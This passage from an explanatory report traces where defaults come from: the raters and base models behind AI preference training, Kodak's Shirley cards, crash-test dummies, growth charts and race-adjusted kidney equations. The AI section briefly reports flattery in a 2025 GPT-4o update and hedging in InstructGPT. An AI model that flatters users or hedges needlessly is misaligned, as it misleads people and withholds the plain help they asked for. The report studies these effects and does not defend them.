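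In the first of four experiments, Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as yes or no.

- Women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than men's ratings did.
- Liberals' ratings produced emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than conservatives' ratings did.
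- White participants' ratings produced emotional awareness scores 0.046 higher than Black participants' ratings did.

A difference of 0.049 means GPT-4o-mini classified about five more answers in every 100 as emotionally aware. Changing whose toxicity ratings the models learned from had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and changing whose emotional awareness ratings they learned from had no significant effect on toxicity.

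The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings, but each person rated only a few randomly chosen answers, so the groups wouldn't have rated all the same ones. Part of the measured difference may therefore come from which answers each group rated. This matters most for the comparison by ethnicity, because the 138 Black participants could have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness for a pool of 1,761 answers.

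Testing seven models doesn't solve this problem, because they all learned from the same sets of ratings. Their agreement suggests that the result is not a quirk of one model, but it doesn't show that another sample of raters would produce the same effect. All seven were also versions with weakened or missing safety training, so the results may not carry over to commercial chatbots.

GPT-4o-mini's scores add another reference population, because they depend on that model's standards for toxicity and emotional awareness. Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, so they may have been applying a different standard. A model trained on their ratings could suit them well and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on average. If GPT-4o-mini's scoring favored one group's preferences, averaging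 over many answers would not remove that bias the way it tends to remove random errors.

### Rating scales, disagreement and algorithms

Ali and colleagues' second experiment compared rating scales, the third compared ways of handling disagreement, and the fourth compared two training methods, DPO and GRPO. They describe the effects of these choices as even stronger than those of the raters' demographics. They report, for example, that a five-point scale was 22% more effective than a two-point one, and that keeping every rating was 53% more effective than taking a majority vote. But those percentages compare one reduction in toxicity with another, while the group effects are given in percentage points. The table puts all the effects on the same 0-to-1 scale.

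| What changed | Difference in score | Were the datasets comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 (toxicity) | Equal numbers of ratings, though not all of the same answers |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | 0.046 (emotional awareness) | Equal numbers of ratings, though not all of the same answers |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | 0.049 (emotional awareness) | Equal numbers of ratings, though not all of the same answers |
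| Five-point scale instead of two-point | 0.044 (toxicity) | The two-point version left out neutral ratings |
| Average rating instead of majority vote | 0.071 (toxicity) | One label per answer in both |
| Every rating instead of majority vote | 0.084 (toxicity) | About three times as many labels when keeping every rating |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 (toxicity) | Same amount of data |

By this measure, the choice between a five-point and a two-point scale mattered about as much as the choice of group. The handling of disagreement and the training algorithm mattered more.

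The amount of data can't fully explain why keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than majority vote did. Keeping every rating did provide more data, because about three people rated each answer and a majority vote reduces their ratings to one label. But averaging also leaves one label per answer, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242) and more than majority vote (0.158).

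Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority views, but a simpler explanation is that their majority vote would often have been one person's rating chosen by chance. With two or three raters and five possible ratings, there will often be no majority, and they broke ties at random. Using only the first rater's judgement gave almost the same result, a reduction of 0.146. A vote among a hundred people might work quite differently.

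Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed had the weakest effect, a reduction of 0.039. Raters gave identical ratings to only about 15% of the answers, which would leave roughly 260 to learn from. The weak effect may be due more to the small amount of data than to the consensus requirement.

In the fourth experiment, the models learned from the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. Training with DPO on the toxicity ratings alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, so adding a second goal reduced progress on the first. Changing the algorithm or the goals could therefore affect the default more than replacing all the male raters with women.

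### What happens when the base model changes

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes the opposite experiment, in which the preference data stayed the same and the base model changed. The experiment tested how far preference training could close the gap between Llama's leaning towards words of agency and Gemma's towards words of communion. In one earlier comparison, a single developer had trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same preference data. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

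To control the comparison, the researchers trained their own reward models, built on small versions of Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), with identical data and settings. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and checked how it scored every word in its vocabulary as a reply to the same question. The difference between the two models was largest at the start and narrowed early in training, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

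The preference data raised the Gemma version's scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors", while it raised the Llama version's scores for words such as "families". The two models' scores became more similar but still differed.

The researchers also trained models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the final gap, and at least about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate it. The choice between two datasets made little difference. Even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between either model and a third built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. A pair of reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a training method that preserves more of the base model.

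Anthropic's published dataset of about 160,000 comparisons is only slightly larger than the size at which the Llama–Gemma gap shrank. Many academic datasets are far smaller. A reward model trained on the judgements of a few thousand carefully chosen people may therefore still reflect many of its base model's values.

The evidence that the base model matters is stronger than the evidence for demographic effects, because the two reward models learned from the same choices. The main limitation is that the researchers tested one-word answers, so it is hard to know how a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" would affect a long reply about whether to move closer to one's parents. The controlled experiment also used small models, but the same contrast appeared in a separate comparison of Llama and Gemma language models with up to 70 billion parameters, where the difference generally grew with model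 size.

The controlled experiment started from versions of Llama and Gemma that their developers had already trained to follow instructions, but the base models showed the same difference before that training.

### How much demographics explain

The small group effects in Ali and colleagues' experiment are consistent with other studies in which demographics explain little about people's judgements. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the judgements of 550 raters by nationality, age and gender. For each trait, such as empathy or impulsiveness, they calculated how often each group chose the action that showed more of it. Men and women differed by no more than two percentage points on any trait, and English and American raters by no more than four. The largest difference between age groups was six points. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose the more empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41%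 for those aged 45 to 54.

These averages could hide differences that cancel out. If women were more likely than men to recommend forgiving a friend but less likely to recommend forgiving a colleague, their overall rates could still match. Only about 7% of the ratings came from people who were neither English nor American, so the study provides little evidence about the rest of the world. Taubenfeld and colleagues also didn't train a model on the ratings.

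Other results point the same way:

- Ali and colleagues found no significant difference between German and American raters on any of their five measures. They compared various groups with a reference group 70 times across those measures, and only seven of the differences were significant.
- Meta's survey found that the two value dimensions explained little of the variation between its five countries, although people within each country differed widely.
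- In Li and colleagues' harm ratings, too, personal traits explained very little.

People in the same demographic group often disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. Alpha was only 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A developer who knows a rater's politics can therefore only roughly predict what that person will call toxic.

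Balancing a pool of raters by age, gender and nationality may change the default very little, but the choice of raters can still matter. A pool of 40 people can have unusual tastes that no demographic survey would record, especially if the company chose them because they agreed with its staff. When a vote is close, even a difference of four or five points between groups can change which answer wins. Groups may also differ more on contested political or religious questions than on the everyday advice in Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas.

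### Which defaults have a known source

GPT-4o's flattery is still the clearest case of people's feedback changing a released product, but that feedback came from users' clicks, not from hired raters. If OpenAI's researchers were right about InstructGPT's hedging, the raters' instructions contributed to it at least as much as the raters themselves did. Ali and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that who the raters are makes a difference, and the difference it found was small.

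| Default | Most likely source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update | Users' clicks, together with other changes | Good, from OpenAI's own account, but without separate tests |
| Small differences in toxicity and emotional awareness | Which group of raters supplied the training data | Moderate, from one experiment on small models |
| Preference for words of agency or communion | Base model | Strong, from training on identical preference data |
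| Secular and self-expressive answers | Candidate responses help keep them in place, but their origin is unknown | Strong for their persistence, weak for their origin |
| Lower scores for African American English | Unknown | No test has separated raters from other causes |
| Closest match with less-educated Southern Americans | Unknown | The match itself may partly reflect the method |
| Similar personal advice from rival models | Unknown | Chance differences between rater pools are an unlikely explanation |

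Most studies of the defaults of unknown origin never changed the raters, so these defaults are not evidence against raters as their source. In a better experiment, two groups would judge the same varied set of answers, and researchers would train separate copies of one base model on each group's choices. People from both groups, instead of an AI judge, would then compare the results. Community Alignment already contains many prompts that at least ten people judged, so researchers could begin without collecting new preference data.

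## How were the film card and the male crash dummy corrected?

Tracing a default to its source has been hard in other fields too. For decades, laboratories that printed colour film calibrated their machines with a picture of a light-skinned woman, and dark skin often came out badly. The film's chemistry, the photographer's lighting and the laboratories' hurried routine also contributed to the problem, so a better picture alone could not have solved it.

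### How a laboratory matched its prints to the card

By the mid-twentieth century, most Americans took their family pictures on Kodak film, and Kodak also supplied many laboratories with printers. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *Shirley Cards* explains how a laboratory set up its printer. Kodak sent a print of its reference card and a negative of the same picture. A technician printed the negative, compared the result with Kodak's print, and adjusted the printer if the colours differed. Once the two matched, the laboratory ran hundreds of rolls of customers' film through the printer each day.

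The card showed a woman in high-contrast clothing beside colour patches and a grey scale, and it often carried the word "NORMAL". Technicians called it a Shirley card, apparently after the first model, and kept the name when other women replaced her. Lorna Roth, a communications scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, began looking into the cards in 1995. In Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016), Roth writes that the Shirleys were all light-skinned, anonymous and Western-looking.

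Matching prints in this way let two distant laboratories print the same negative alike, as calibration should. But the technician checked only pale skin. A darker face, or one in different light, might have needed different settings. One-hour laboratories seldom changed the settings between pictures, because they sold speed and low prices.

### What the film could not record

Film records detail only within a limited range of brightness, called its dynamic range. Anything darker turns into flat shadow, and anything brighter turns into blank white. A technician could lighten the shadow when printing, but could not add detail that the negative lacked. The card therefore affected how technicians printed a negative, while the film's chemistry limited the detail in the negative itself.

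School photographs help separate the two effects. In the 1950s Kodak had a contract for graduation pictures in Rochester, New York, its home city. Roth writes in Revista ZUM that when dark- and light-skinned children sat together, the dark faces lost their features and the light ones came out too bright. When photographers photographed each child alone, they could compensate, and the results were much better. The laboratories presumably used the same cards for both kinds of picture, so the film's narrow range probably caused the problem in group pictures.

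Photographers could also make the problem worse or better. Ibarionex Perello, who went to a Catholic school in South Los Angeles in the 1970s, tells 99% Invisible that the school's photographer probably measured the light once and used the same exposure for every child. In the photos, light-skinned children looked like themselves, but dark-skinned children looked much darker than they were. Everard Williams Jr., a photography teacher who worked in a one-hour photo lab in the 1980s, agrees that film recorded shadow detail poorly but says a photographer could make up for it with lighting and exposure.

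| Stage | How it favoured light skin | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the picture | One exposure for everyone, chosen for lighter faces | Lighting and exposure for each sitter |
| Film | Too narrow a range for dark and light faces together | A new chemical formula |
| Printing | Settings matched to one light-skinned face | Cards with several skin tones, or separate settings for each picture |

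### Who persuaded Kodak to change

Parents complained about the school pictures in the 1950s. By the 1960s, Black photographers and laboratory operators had also begun to suspect that the film favoured light skin. People at Kodak discussed the parents' complaints, according to Roth, but it was businesses that got the film changed.

Kodak executives told Roth that two of the company's biggest professional accounts prompted the decision in the mid-1960s and 1970s. A chocolate company could not show the difference between milk, bittersweet and dark chocolate in its advertisements, and furniture makers found that different stains and wood grains looked alike in photographs. Both needed film that could distinguish more shades of brown, which photographing brown skin also required. Kodak had other commercial reasons, including wanting to enter the Japanese market, which Fuji dominated.

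The new films took years to appear. In the early 1980s Kodak introduced VeriColor III, a professional portrait film that could capture detail in both a white wedding gown and a black tuxedo in one picture. A consumer film, Gold Max, followed in the 1990s. In 1997 Richard Wien, who managed the research laboratory that developed both films, said Gold Max could photograph "the details of a dark horse in low light".

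The cards changed last, in 1996 and 1997, when Kodak produced two that showed an African, a Caucasian and an Asian woman together, though Roth observes that all three were rather pale. Laboratories adopted the new cards slowly, probably because they were used to the old ones. If Kodak had issued such a card in 1960, technicians could have set their printers more carefully, but the film would still have lost the features of a dark face next to a light one.

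### What is disputed about the film story

Accounts differ on who the first Shirley was and when the card was made. 99% Invisible identifies the model as Shirley Page, a Kodak employee, and dates the card to the 1950s. Roth dates it to the 1940s and thinks the model was probably an office worker or an employee's wife.

99% Invisible reports that Kodak changed its film because it was about to lose its accounts with chocolate and furniture companies. Roth's written account more cautiously presents the clients' complaints as a catalyst. Both versions depend on Kodak insiders' memories, and years passed between the complaints and the films, so competition with Fuji and ordinary research may have played a larger part. The insiders agree that skin tone was not the reason. Earl Kage, who had managed Kodak's research studios, told Roth that "it was never Black flesh that was addressed as a serious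 problem".

Roth suspects that the dark horse was a coded way to tell customers that Gold Max suited dark skin without admitting that earlier films had not. That is plausible, but a film that records detail in deep shadow would also photograph a dark horse well.

Physics was part of the problem, because dark skin reflects less light and is harder to record, but Kodak chose how much range to build into a cheap film and which subjects to test. Its technical staff long maintained that physics, not culture, determined how film behaved. Roth reports that from the late 1990s important figures in the industry quietly acknowledged that choices like Kodak's had shaped film and cameras. Kodak's success in widening the range for chocolate and furniture is better evidence than these admissions, because it shows that physics had not set the earlier limit.

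No standards body took part in the correction. Kodak controlled the card and the film and supplied many of the printers, so it could change them without asking anyone, much as an AI developer can now change its rater pool. Parents could not cite a published requirement or an official test that the film had failed. Kodak responded only to complaints from the customers who bought the most film.

### Two skin-tone settings in one camera

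Television studios used a live model as their version of the card. Jan Kasoff, a camera operator at the American network NBC, told Roth that a woman stood in front of the cameras while the crew used her skin to match them, and that she was always white. This caused a problem when the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the interviewer Barbara Walters had to appear together. No single setting suited both, so for a while a studio had to film each with a separate camera and merge the pictures electronically.

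In the early 1990s a team at the Dutch company Philips, working with Ikegami of Japan, built a prototype digital camera to solve this. Roth writes in Revista ZUM that the camera stored two skin-tone standards in separate memory, one for darker skin and one for lighter skin. This avoided a compromise between Goldberg and Walters that might have suited neither. Someone still had to decide how many standards to store and where to divide the ranges.

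Other digital products repeated the mistake. A Hewlett-Packard webcam that went on sale in 2009 tracked light-skinned faces but not dark-skinned ones. In 2010 Nikon's Coolpix S630 kept showing Asian users false blink warnings. Roth blames the makers' choice of test populations and finds that companies usually correct such faults only after a public outcry.

Lighting habits also persisted after the equipment changed. Ava Berkofsky, a cinematographer on the television series *Insecure*, tells 99% Invisible that lighting workshops at film school never used a person of colour as the stand-in. People trained this way often overcompensate by flooding dark-skinned actors with light. Berkofsky instead bounced light off white fabric, which made the actors' skin glow without washing out the scene.

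### Why almost no pilot was average

Kodak's reference was a real person. Engineers who design for bodies often use an average instead, and an average body may belong to nobody.

Gilbert Daniels, an anthropologist working for the US Air Force, tested this in *The "Average Man"?* (1952). He compared 4,063 airmen on ten measurements useful for designing clothes, such as height, chest circumference and sleeve length. A man counted as average on a measurement if he fell within a band around the mean that held roughly a quarter of the men. No man was average on all ten, and only about 3.5% were average in height, chest circumference and sleeve length together.

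If a quarter of men pass each test and the tests are unrelated, about 1.6% of men, or (1/4)³, will pass three tests and about one in a million will pass ten. But body measurements are related. Tall men tend to have long arms, for example. This is why more than 1.6% of the airmen passed three tests, though the relationship was too weak for any of them to pass all ten.

Todd Rose recounts in *The End of Average* (2016) that the Air Force then stopped designing cockpits for the average pilot. It required manufacturers to fit pilots from the 5th to the 95th percentile, meaning everyone except the smallest 5% and the largest 5% on a given measurement. Engineers met the requirement with adjustable seats, foot pedals and helmet straps. Rose's account probably overstates how directly Daniels influenced the change, because some wartime aircraft already had adjustable seats and pedals. The range of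 adjustment also depends on a reference population. A seat that moves far enough for 90% of male pilots may still leave a short woman unable to reach the pedals.

### How a small woman came from a midsize man

A crash dummy's body is fixed, so regulators have to choose which bodies to build. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets car safety rules, gives the history in its report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026). The first dummy entered US regulations in the 1970s. Developers concentrated on a midsize man, at the 50th percentile, and covered more extreme bodies by scaling the design up to a large man and down to a small woman at the 5th percentile, meaning that only about one woman in twenty is smaller.

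Scaling changes a dummy's size and weight but assumes that a woman's body responds to a crash like a smaller copy of a man's. The limits used to score cars can rest on the same assumption. Euro NCAP, a European programme that gives new cars star ratings, set its best-performance limit for the midsize male dummy at 22 mm of chest compression. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that when the programme introduced the small female dummy in 2015, it scaled this limit down to 18 mm. Until 2023, a car scored zero for the chest at 42 mm of compression for both dummies. Euro NCAP then lowered the small female dummy's limit to 34 mm, at which a 65-year-old has a 50% risk of serious injury.

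Ellway and colleagues warn about scaling adult injury limits down for child dummies. Chest compression predicts broken ribs well in adults, but children's ribs are so flexible that they rarely break, so a scaled-down limit may be based on an injury that children rarely get.

### How much greater the risk is for women

NHTSA used records of fatal crashes from 1975 to 2019 to compare men's and women's risk of death in physically similar crashes. Women's risk was 18.3% higher than men's in cars from model years 1960 to 2009. It was 6.3% higher in the front seats of cars from model years 2010 to 2020, a statistically significant reduction in the gap. These figures do not show which sex dies more often overall, because that also depends on who travels, how far and how they drive.

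The older figure averages fifty model years, including many cars built before seat belts and air bags were common. A 2013 NHTSA study that found a 17% difference had the same limitation. According to an NHTSA press release, the difference is smaller still for cars from 2015 to 2020, at 2.9%, but the release gives no margin of error.

The results for injuries are less encouraging. For the study behind the release, the agency built 150 statistical models, each estimating how likely one kind of injury is in one kind of crash. Women had a significantly higher risk in 39 of them (26%). If the study used the usual 5% threshold and there were no real differences, chance would produce about four such results. The models overlap because one crash type combines four of the others, but this is unlikely to explain so large an excess.

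For moderate or worse injuries, women's risk was:

- 46% higher in frontal crashes
- 55% higher in rollovers
- 62% higher for leg and foot injuries in frontal crashes
- 128% higher for foot and ankle injuries in frontal crashes

The release presents these figures as risks, but NHTSA tells Congress that the study estimated odds. For uncommon injuries, the difference is small. If 5% of men in frontal crashes were injured, 46% higher odds for women would mean that about 7.1% of women were injured, a 43% higher risk.

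Most of the differences between men and women in side and rear crashes were not statistically significant, nor were most of those for serious injuries to the head, neck, chest and abdomen in frontal crashes. This doesn't establish that men and women are equally safe in those cases, because serious injuries are rarer and a study with fewer of them to compare can miss a real difference. The crashes date from 2000 to 2022 and involved many older cars, so the results can't show whether the gap in injuries has narrowed as the gap in deaths has.

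Height had no significant association with risk for 86% of the injuries in the study. This suggests that a woman's shape, bones or posture may matter more than her height, so a scaled-down male dummy may not be a reasonable stand-in. However, the statistical models also included sex and body mass, which overlap with height and could hide some of its effect.

Another NHTSA study examined individual deaths in cars with modern belts and air bags. Factors specific to the person, such as age, height, belt use and seat position, contributed to the deaths of 32% of the women and 18% of the men. Some of these factors are unrelated to the body a dummy represents. For instance, a person who sits very close to the steering wheel may be in danger even in a car that performs well with a female dummy in the standard position.

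### What narrowed the gap before the new dummy arrived

The Department of Transportation unveiled the design of an advanced female dummy, the THOR-05F, in November 2025. The 6.3% and 2.9% figures come from cars that were already on the road by then, so something other than this dummy must have made them safer for women.

NHTSA gives most of the credit to better restraints, particularly dual-stage air bags and load-limiting seat belts. A dual-stage air bag can inflate with less force in a milder crash. A load-limiting belt lets out some webbing when the pull on the chest reaches a set level, which reduces the force on the ribs. Both features make restraints less harmful to people who are lighter or more fragile than the midsize man, whatever their sex.

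The older small female dummy probably helped too. NHTSA says that standards using the midsize male and small female dummies together have improved safety for occupants generally. Even though engineers had derived the small dummy from a man, a manufacturer had a reason to redesign an air bag that hit it with enough force to injure a person. An inaccurate reference for women may therefore have prevented deaths that would have occurred with no reference for them at all.

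The comparison of model years can't show how much each change helped, because belts, air bags, body structures and tests all changed over the same period. A fairer trial would compare cars that differed only in whether their makers had tested them with a female dummy, but manufacturers have no reason to build such pairs.

There is still a case for a better dummy even with a smaller gap in deaths. NHTSA found the largest difference between women and men in foot and ankle injuries. Broken ankles seldom kill, but they can disable people for years. The agency is studying whether having a foot on the brake or accelerator at impact affects the risk of these injuries.

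### What the THOR-05F changes

The current small female dummy for frontal crashes is part of the Hybrid III family. The THOR-05F represents a woman of the same size, but its shape and crash response are based on data on female bodies. It has more than 150 sensors and can take three times as many injury measurements as current dummies, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025). These measurements cover the brain, chest, abdomen, pelvis and lower legs.

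Engineers judge how human-like a dummy is by subjecting it and a body donated to research to the same impact. NHTSA scores the difference between the two responses, and a lower score means a closer match. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 1.21 for the THOR-05F and 2.66 for the Hybrid III small female. The chest score improved most, from 4.25 to 1.50.

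The new dummy is a clear improvement, but even these scores depend partly on data from men. To test the upper chest, engineers hit the dummy with a 14-kilogram probe at 4.3 metres per second and compared the result with data from only six small women. For the lower chest, they used scaled-down data from seven midsize men.

The dummy had to be strong as well as accurate. When NHTSA put the 2018 version in the back seat for a simulated crash at 56 km/h, its ribs bent permanently and some sensors broke. A redesigned chest survived the same test, but the score for likeness was slightly worse, at 1.5 instead of 1.4. NHTSA then ran 570 tests at four laboratories to see whether different copies of the dummy gave similar readings, since otherwise a car could pass in one laboratory and fail in another. On every measure, the standard deviation was less than 10% of the average.

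### Why publishing the design did not make it mandatory

The November 2025 release gave dummy makers the specifications to build the THOR-05F and let car companies start testing with it, but did not require anyone to use it. NHTSA must first issue a final rule that adds the dummy to its regulations. It would then consider the dummy separately for compulsory safety standards and for the voluntary star ratings of its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP).

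Researchers are also still developing the injury criteria that translate the dummy's readings into a chance of injury. A sensor may show that the chest has compressed by 30 mm, but a regulator can't set a limit without knowing how many women would be hurt at that compression. NHTSA still has to finish the instructions for seating the dummy and test the updated version in a range of cars.

The legal steps can take years. NHTSA proposed adding the male counterpart, an advanced midsize dummy called the THOR-50M, to its regulations in 2023 and was still considering public comments when it reported to Congress in 2026. A House committee had already noted in 2021 that the agency had worked on such dummies, male and female, for almost 15 years, and asked for frontal tests that were equitable for male and female drivers.

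NHTSA's earlier *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* lists the use of the THOR-05F in front and rear seats among long-term changes to the ratings for 2024 to 2033. In its 2026 report, NHTSA said it hoped to meet or beat the roadmap's deadlines. But PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency proposed delaying its updated crash-protection ratings by two years and invited comments until October. The delay may not apply to the THOR-05F, which is a separate item on the roadmap.

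| Programme | Compulsory? | How its frontal tests represent women in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US safety standards | Yes | Hybrid III small female |
| US star ratings | No | Hybrid III small female |
| UN regulations | Yes, where countries apply them | Small female dummy in a full-width test |
| Euro NCAP ratings | No | Hybrid III small female, in more seats and at more speeds than before |

The law represents women in crash tests, but only with a small female dummy. UN Regulation No. 137 requires a test in which a car hits a wall across its full width, and it sets a 34 mm chest limit for that dummy. Ellway and colleagues use the same limit, so they go too far when they write that carmakers design restraints mainly for the midsize man because the law requires nothing else.

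Euro NCAP can move faster than legislators because it only has to publish ratings, which manufacturers want to do well in. Since January 2026, its frontal assessment has combined small women, midsize men and large men with impacts at 35, 50 and 56 km/h. The small female dummy is in the driver's seat in the new 35 km/h test and beside the male driver dummy in the 50 km/h test. Crashing a car for every combination would cost too much, so manufacturers also submit computer simulations, which Euro NCAP checks against sled tests. Euro NCAP wants to reward restraints that adapt to the occupant, the approach the Air Force took with its cockpits. It is considering the THOR-05F for 2029.

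### Is a small woman the right woman?

The argument for a small female dummy is that it represents one end of a range of body sizes. If a restraint protects both a small woman and a midsize man, it should protect most people between them, so a regulator needs only two dummies. But the two also differ in sex. An average woman's pelvis, ribs and neck differ from those of a man her height, so she is not simply halfway between a small woman and an average man. NHTSA also found that height seldom had a significant association with injury, which makes it harder to assume that size is what matters.

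An average-sized female dummy would also represent more women. As Ellway and colleagues point out, far more people are close to the middle of the size range than to its ends. A dummy at the 5th percentile protects women who might otherwise be overlooked, but most women are considerably larger.

Rear impacts provide the most direct evidence. Even at low speed they can cause whiplash, a common and sometimes disabling injury to the soft tissue of the neck. Svensson (2026) reports tests at 16 km/h with an average female and an average male dummy in the seats of two cars, a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. Insurance and injury data had already shown that these seats protected men and women differently on the road. The two dummies moved noticeably differently, so a test with only one of them could not show how well a seat would protect the other sex.

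Two seats at one speed are too few to say how large the problem is across all cars, and a difference in movement does not necessarily mean a difference in injury. Svensson also notes that some cars protect women relatively better than men, although most do the reverse. But the tests do undermine regulators' and rating programmes' practice of using the average man to represent the average adult.

An average female dummy, the EvaRID, now exists for whiplash. Researchers made it by scaling and adapting a male dummy to female measurements, then checked it against tests with volunteers. The first physical prototypes appeared in 2025. China's rating programme plans to try the EvaRID in rear seats from 2027, and Euro NCAP hopes to use it in front seats from 2029. NHTSA has not decided whether it needs an average female dummy for frontal crashes, but it is collecting data that would help to build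 one.

Computer models may make it less important which woman is chosen as the standard. Euro NCAP plans to add a simulated average woman in 2029, since no physical dummy of that size exists for its frontal and side tests. NHTSA already supports such a model and has used others to vary rib cage and pelvis shapes, taken from CT scans, while keeping body size the same. A manufacturer could then test a seat belt on hundreds of different simulated midsize women, none of whom would have to be average on every measurement.

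## How did health bodies replace their reference populations?

Doctors compare patients with reference populations using growth charts, equations and devices calibrated on volunteers. Since 2006, health bodies have revised the references behind common measurements of children's growth, kidney function, lung function and blood oxygen. Unlike Kodak, they published their reasons, and researchers have estimated whose diagnoses changed as a result.

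### Growth charts from six countries

From the late 1970s, WHO recommended growth charts based on American children for use worldwide. According to CDC, the US public health agency, the data came from national surveys and the Fels Longitudinal Growth Study, a long-running American project. *Underdiagnosis of malnutrition in infants and young children in Rwanda* reports that the infants were mainly formula-fed, middle-class children measured in Ohio between 1929 and 1975. National programmes in more than a hundred countries came to use the charts.

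A chart converts a child's size into a z-score:

$$z = \frac{\text{child's measurement} - \text{reference median}}{\text{reference standard deviation}}$$

Health workers call a child stunted if the child's height-for-age z-score is below −2, so the number of children counted as stunted in a country depends partly on who was in the reference population.

The American charts fitted breastfed babies badly. These babies usually gain weight more slowly than formula-fed babies after the first few months, so a healthy one could seem to be falling behind, and a nurse might advise the mother to add formula. *Implication of New WHO Growth Standards on Identification of Risk Factors* adds that the American researchers had measured infants too rarely to describe their early growth precisely. Still, in a variety of settings, the old charts had reliably identified children at higher risk of dying.

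WHO reviewed the American charts in 1993 and concluded that it needed new ones. Its governing body, the World Health Assembly, agreed in 1994. Between 1997 and 2003, researchers measured about 8,500 children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. In 2006, WHO published the new standards, 29 years after the American charts appeared.

The new sample was more international, and WHO chose healthy children living in conditions that favoured growth, whose mothers breastfed and did not smoke, as *Algorithms for converting estimates of child malnutrition based on the NCHS reference* explains. WHO used the sample to set a prescriptive standard for how children everywhere should grow, rather than to describe the world's average child.

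Including undernourished children in the reference population would have lowered the standard. Suppose that well-nourished two-year-olds average 87 cm in height, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The cutoff for stunting, two standard deviations below the average, is then 81 cm. If 30% of the reference instead consists of undernourished children who average 81 cm, with the same spread, the overall average falls to 85.2 cm, the standard deviation rises to about 4.1 cm, and the cutoff drops to about 77 cm. A child who is 79 cm tall would count as stunted by the first reference but not by the second. *Challenges in Use of Adolescent Anthropometry for Understanding the Burden of Malnutrition* warns that even a nationally representative reference can mix healthy and unhealthy children in this way.

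The new standards raised the measured rates of stunting throughout childhood and of underweight at some ages, although no child's size had changed. The switch also made it harder to compare new surveys with old ones, so researchers developed formulas to convert the earlier figures.

### One standard for every country?

According to *Development of a New Growth Standard for Breastfed Chinese Infants*, 125 of the 180 countries that answered a WHO survey had adopted the WHO standards and 25 were considering it. The other 30 had not adopted them, mostly because they preferred local standards.

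The case for a single standard depends on the assumption that healthy, well-fed young children grow much alike. If so, a local reference from a poor country would make the effects of poverty look normal. Supporters of local standards argue that healthy children may still differ in size between populations. A single cutoff would then label some healthy children as malnourished and miss others who are ill.

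The evidence mostly supports the WHO standards on height but is less clear on weight. *Implications of adopting the WHO 2006 Child Growth Standard in the UK* (Wright, Lakshman and colleagues, 2007) compared the standards with two groups of British children. The children's length fitted well at every age after birth. Their weight was above the WHO median at birth and close to it by two to four months, but later diverged from it. The heights of three- and four-year-olds in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod also fitted the standards well.

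A local reference can be stricter than an international one. Among 15,886 Chinese children under five, China's own reference classified 8.7% as underweight, compared with 4.8% under the WHO standards. For stunting, the figures were 17.2% and 16.1%. One likely reason is that Chinese researchers have built national charts from urban children, as *Construction of a New Growth References for China* describes. Urban children tend to be better fed than rural children, so the charts may set a higher target for everyone.

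WHO replaced its reference population only for children up to the age of five, the ages covered by its new data and the international standards. For ages 5 to 19, it still uses a reference that it rebuilt in 2007 from the original American data. *The height-, weight- and BMI-for-age of preschool children from Nizhny Novgorod city* found that this reference fitted Russian children over five poorly.

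### Why kidney equations included race

Doctors rarely measure kidney function directly, because they would have to infuse a chemical into the patient's blood and track how quickly the kidneys remove it. They usually use an equation to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. The equation uses the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle.

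The first widely used equation, from 1999, also included a term for whether the patient was Black. Its developers justified this by writing that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons", which *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls a misconception without evidence. More muscle would mean more creatinine at the same kidney function, so the equation gave Black patients a higher estimate. The race term added 21.2% to the estimate, and the one in a 2009 successor added 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

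The data for these equations came from large American cohorts. *Kidney function estimation equations* reports that researchers used data from 8,254 people to develop the 2009 version and from 3,896 to check it. Unlike a film card that showed only light skin, the data included Black people. The problem was that the equations applied an average difference between two groups to every Black patient, however muscular or slight.

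The race term mattered most near a GFR of 20 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size), because American patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant below that level. A Black patient whose 2009 estimate would have been 18 without the race term got 20.9 with it, and so could not yet start accumulating time.

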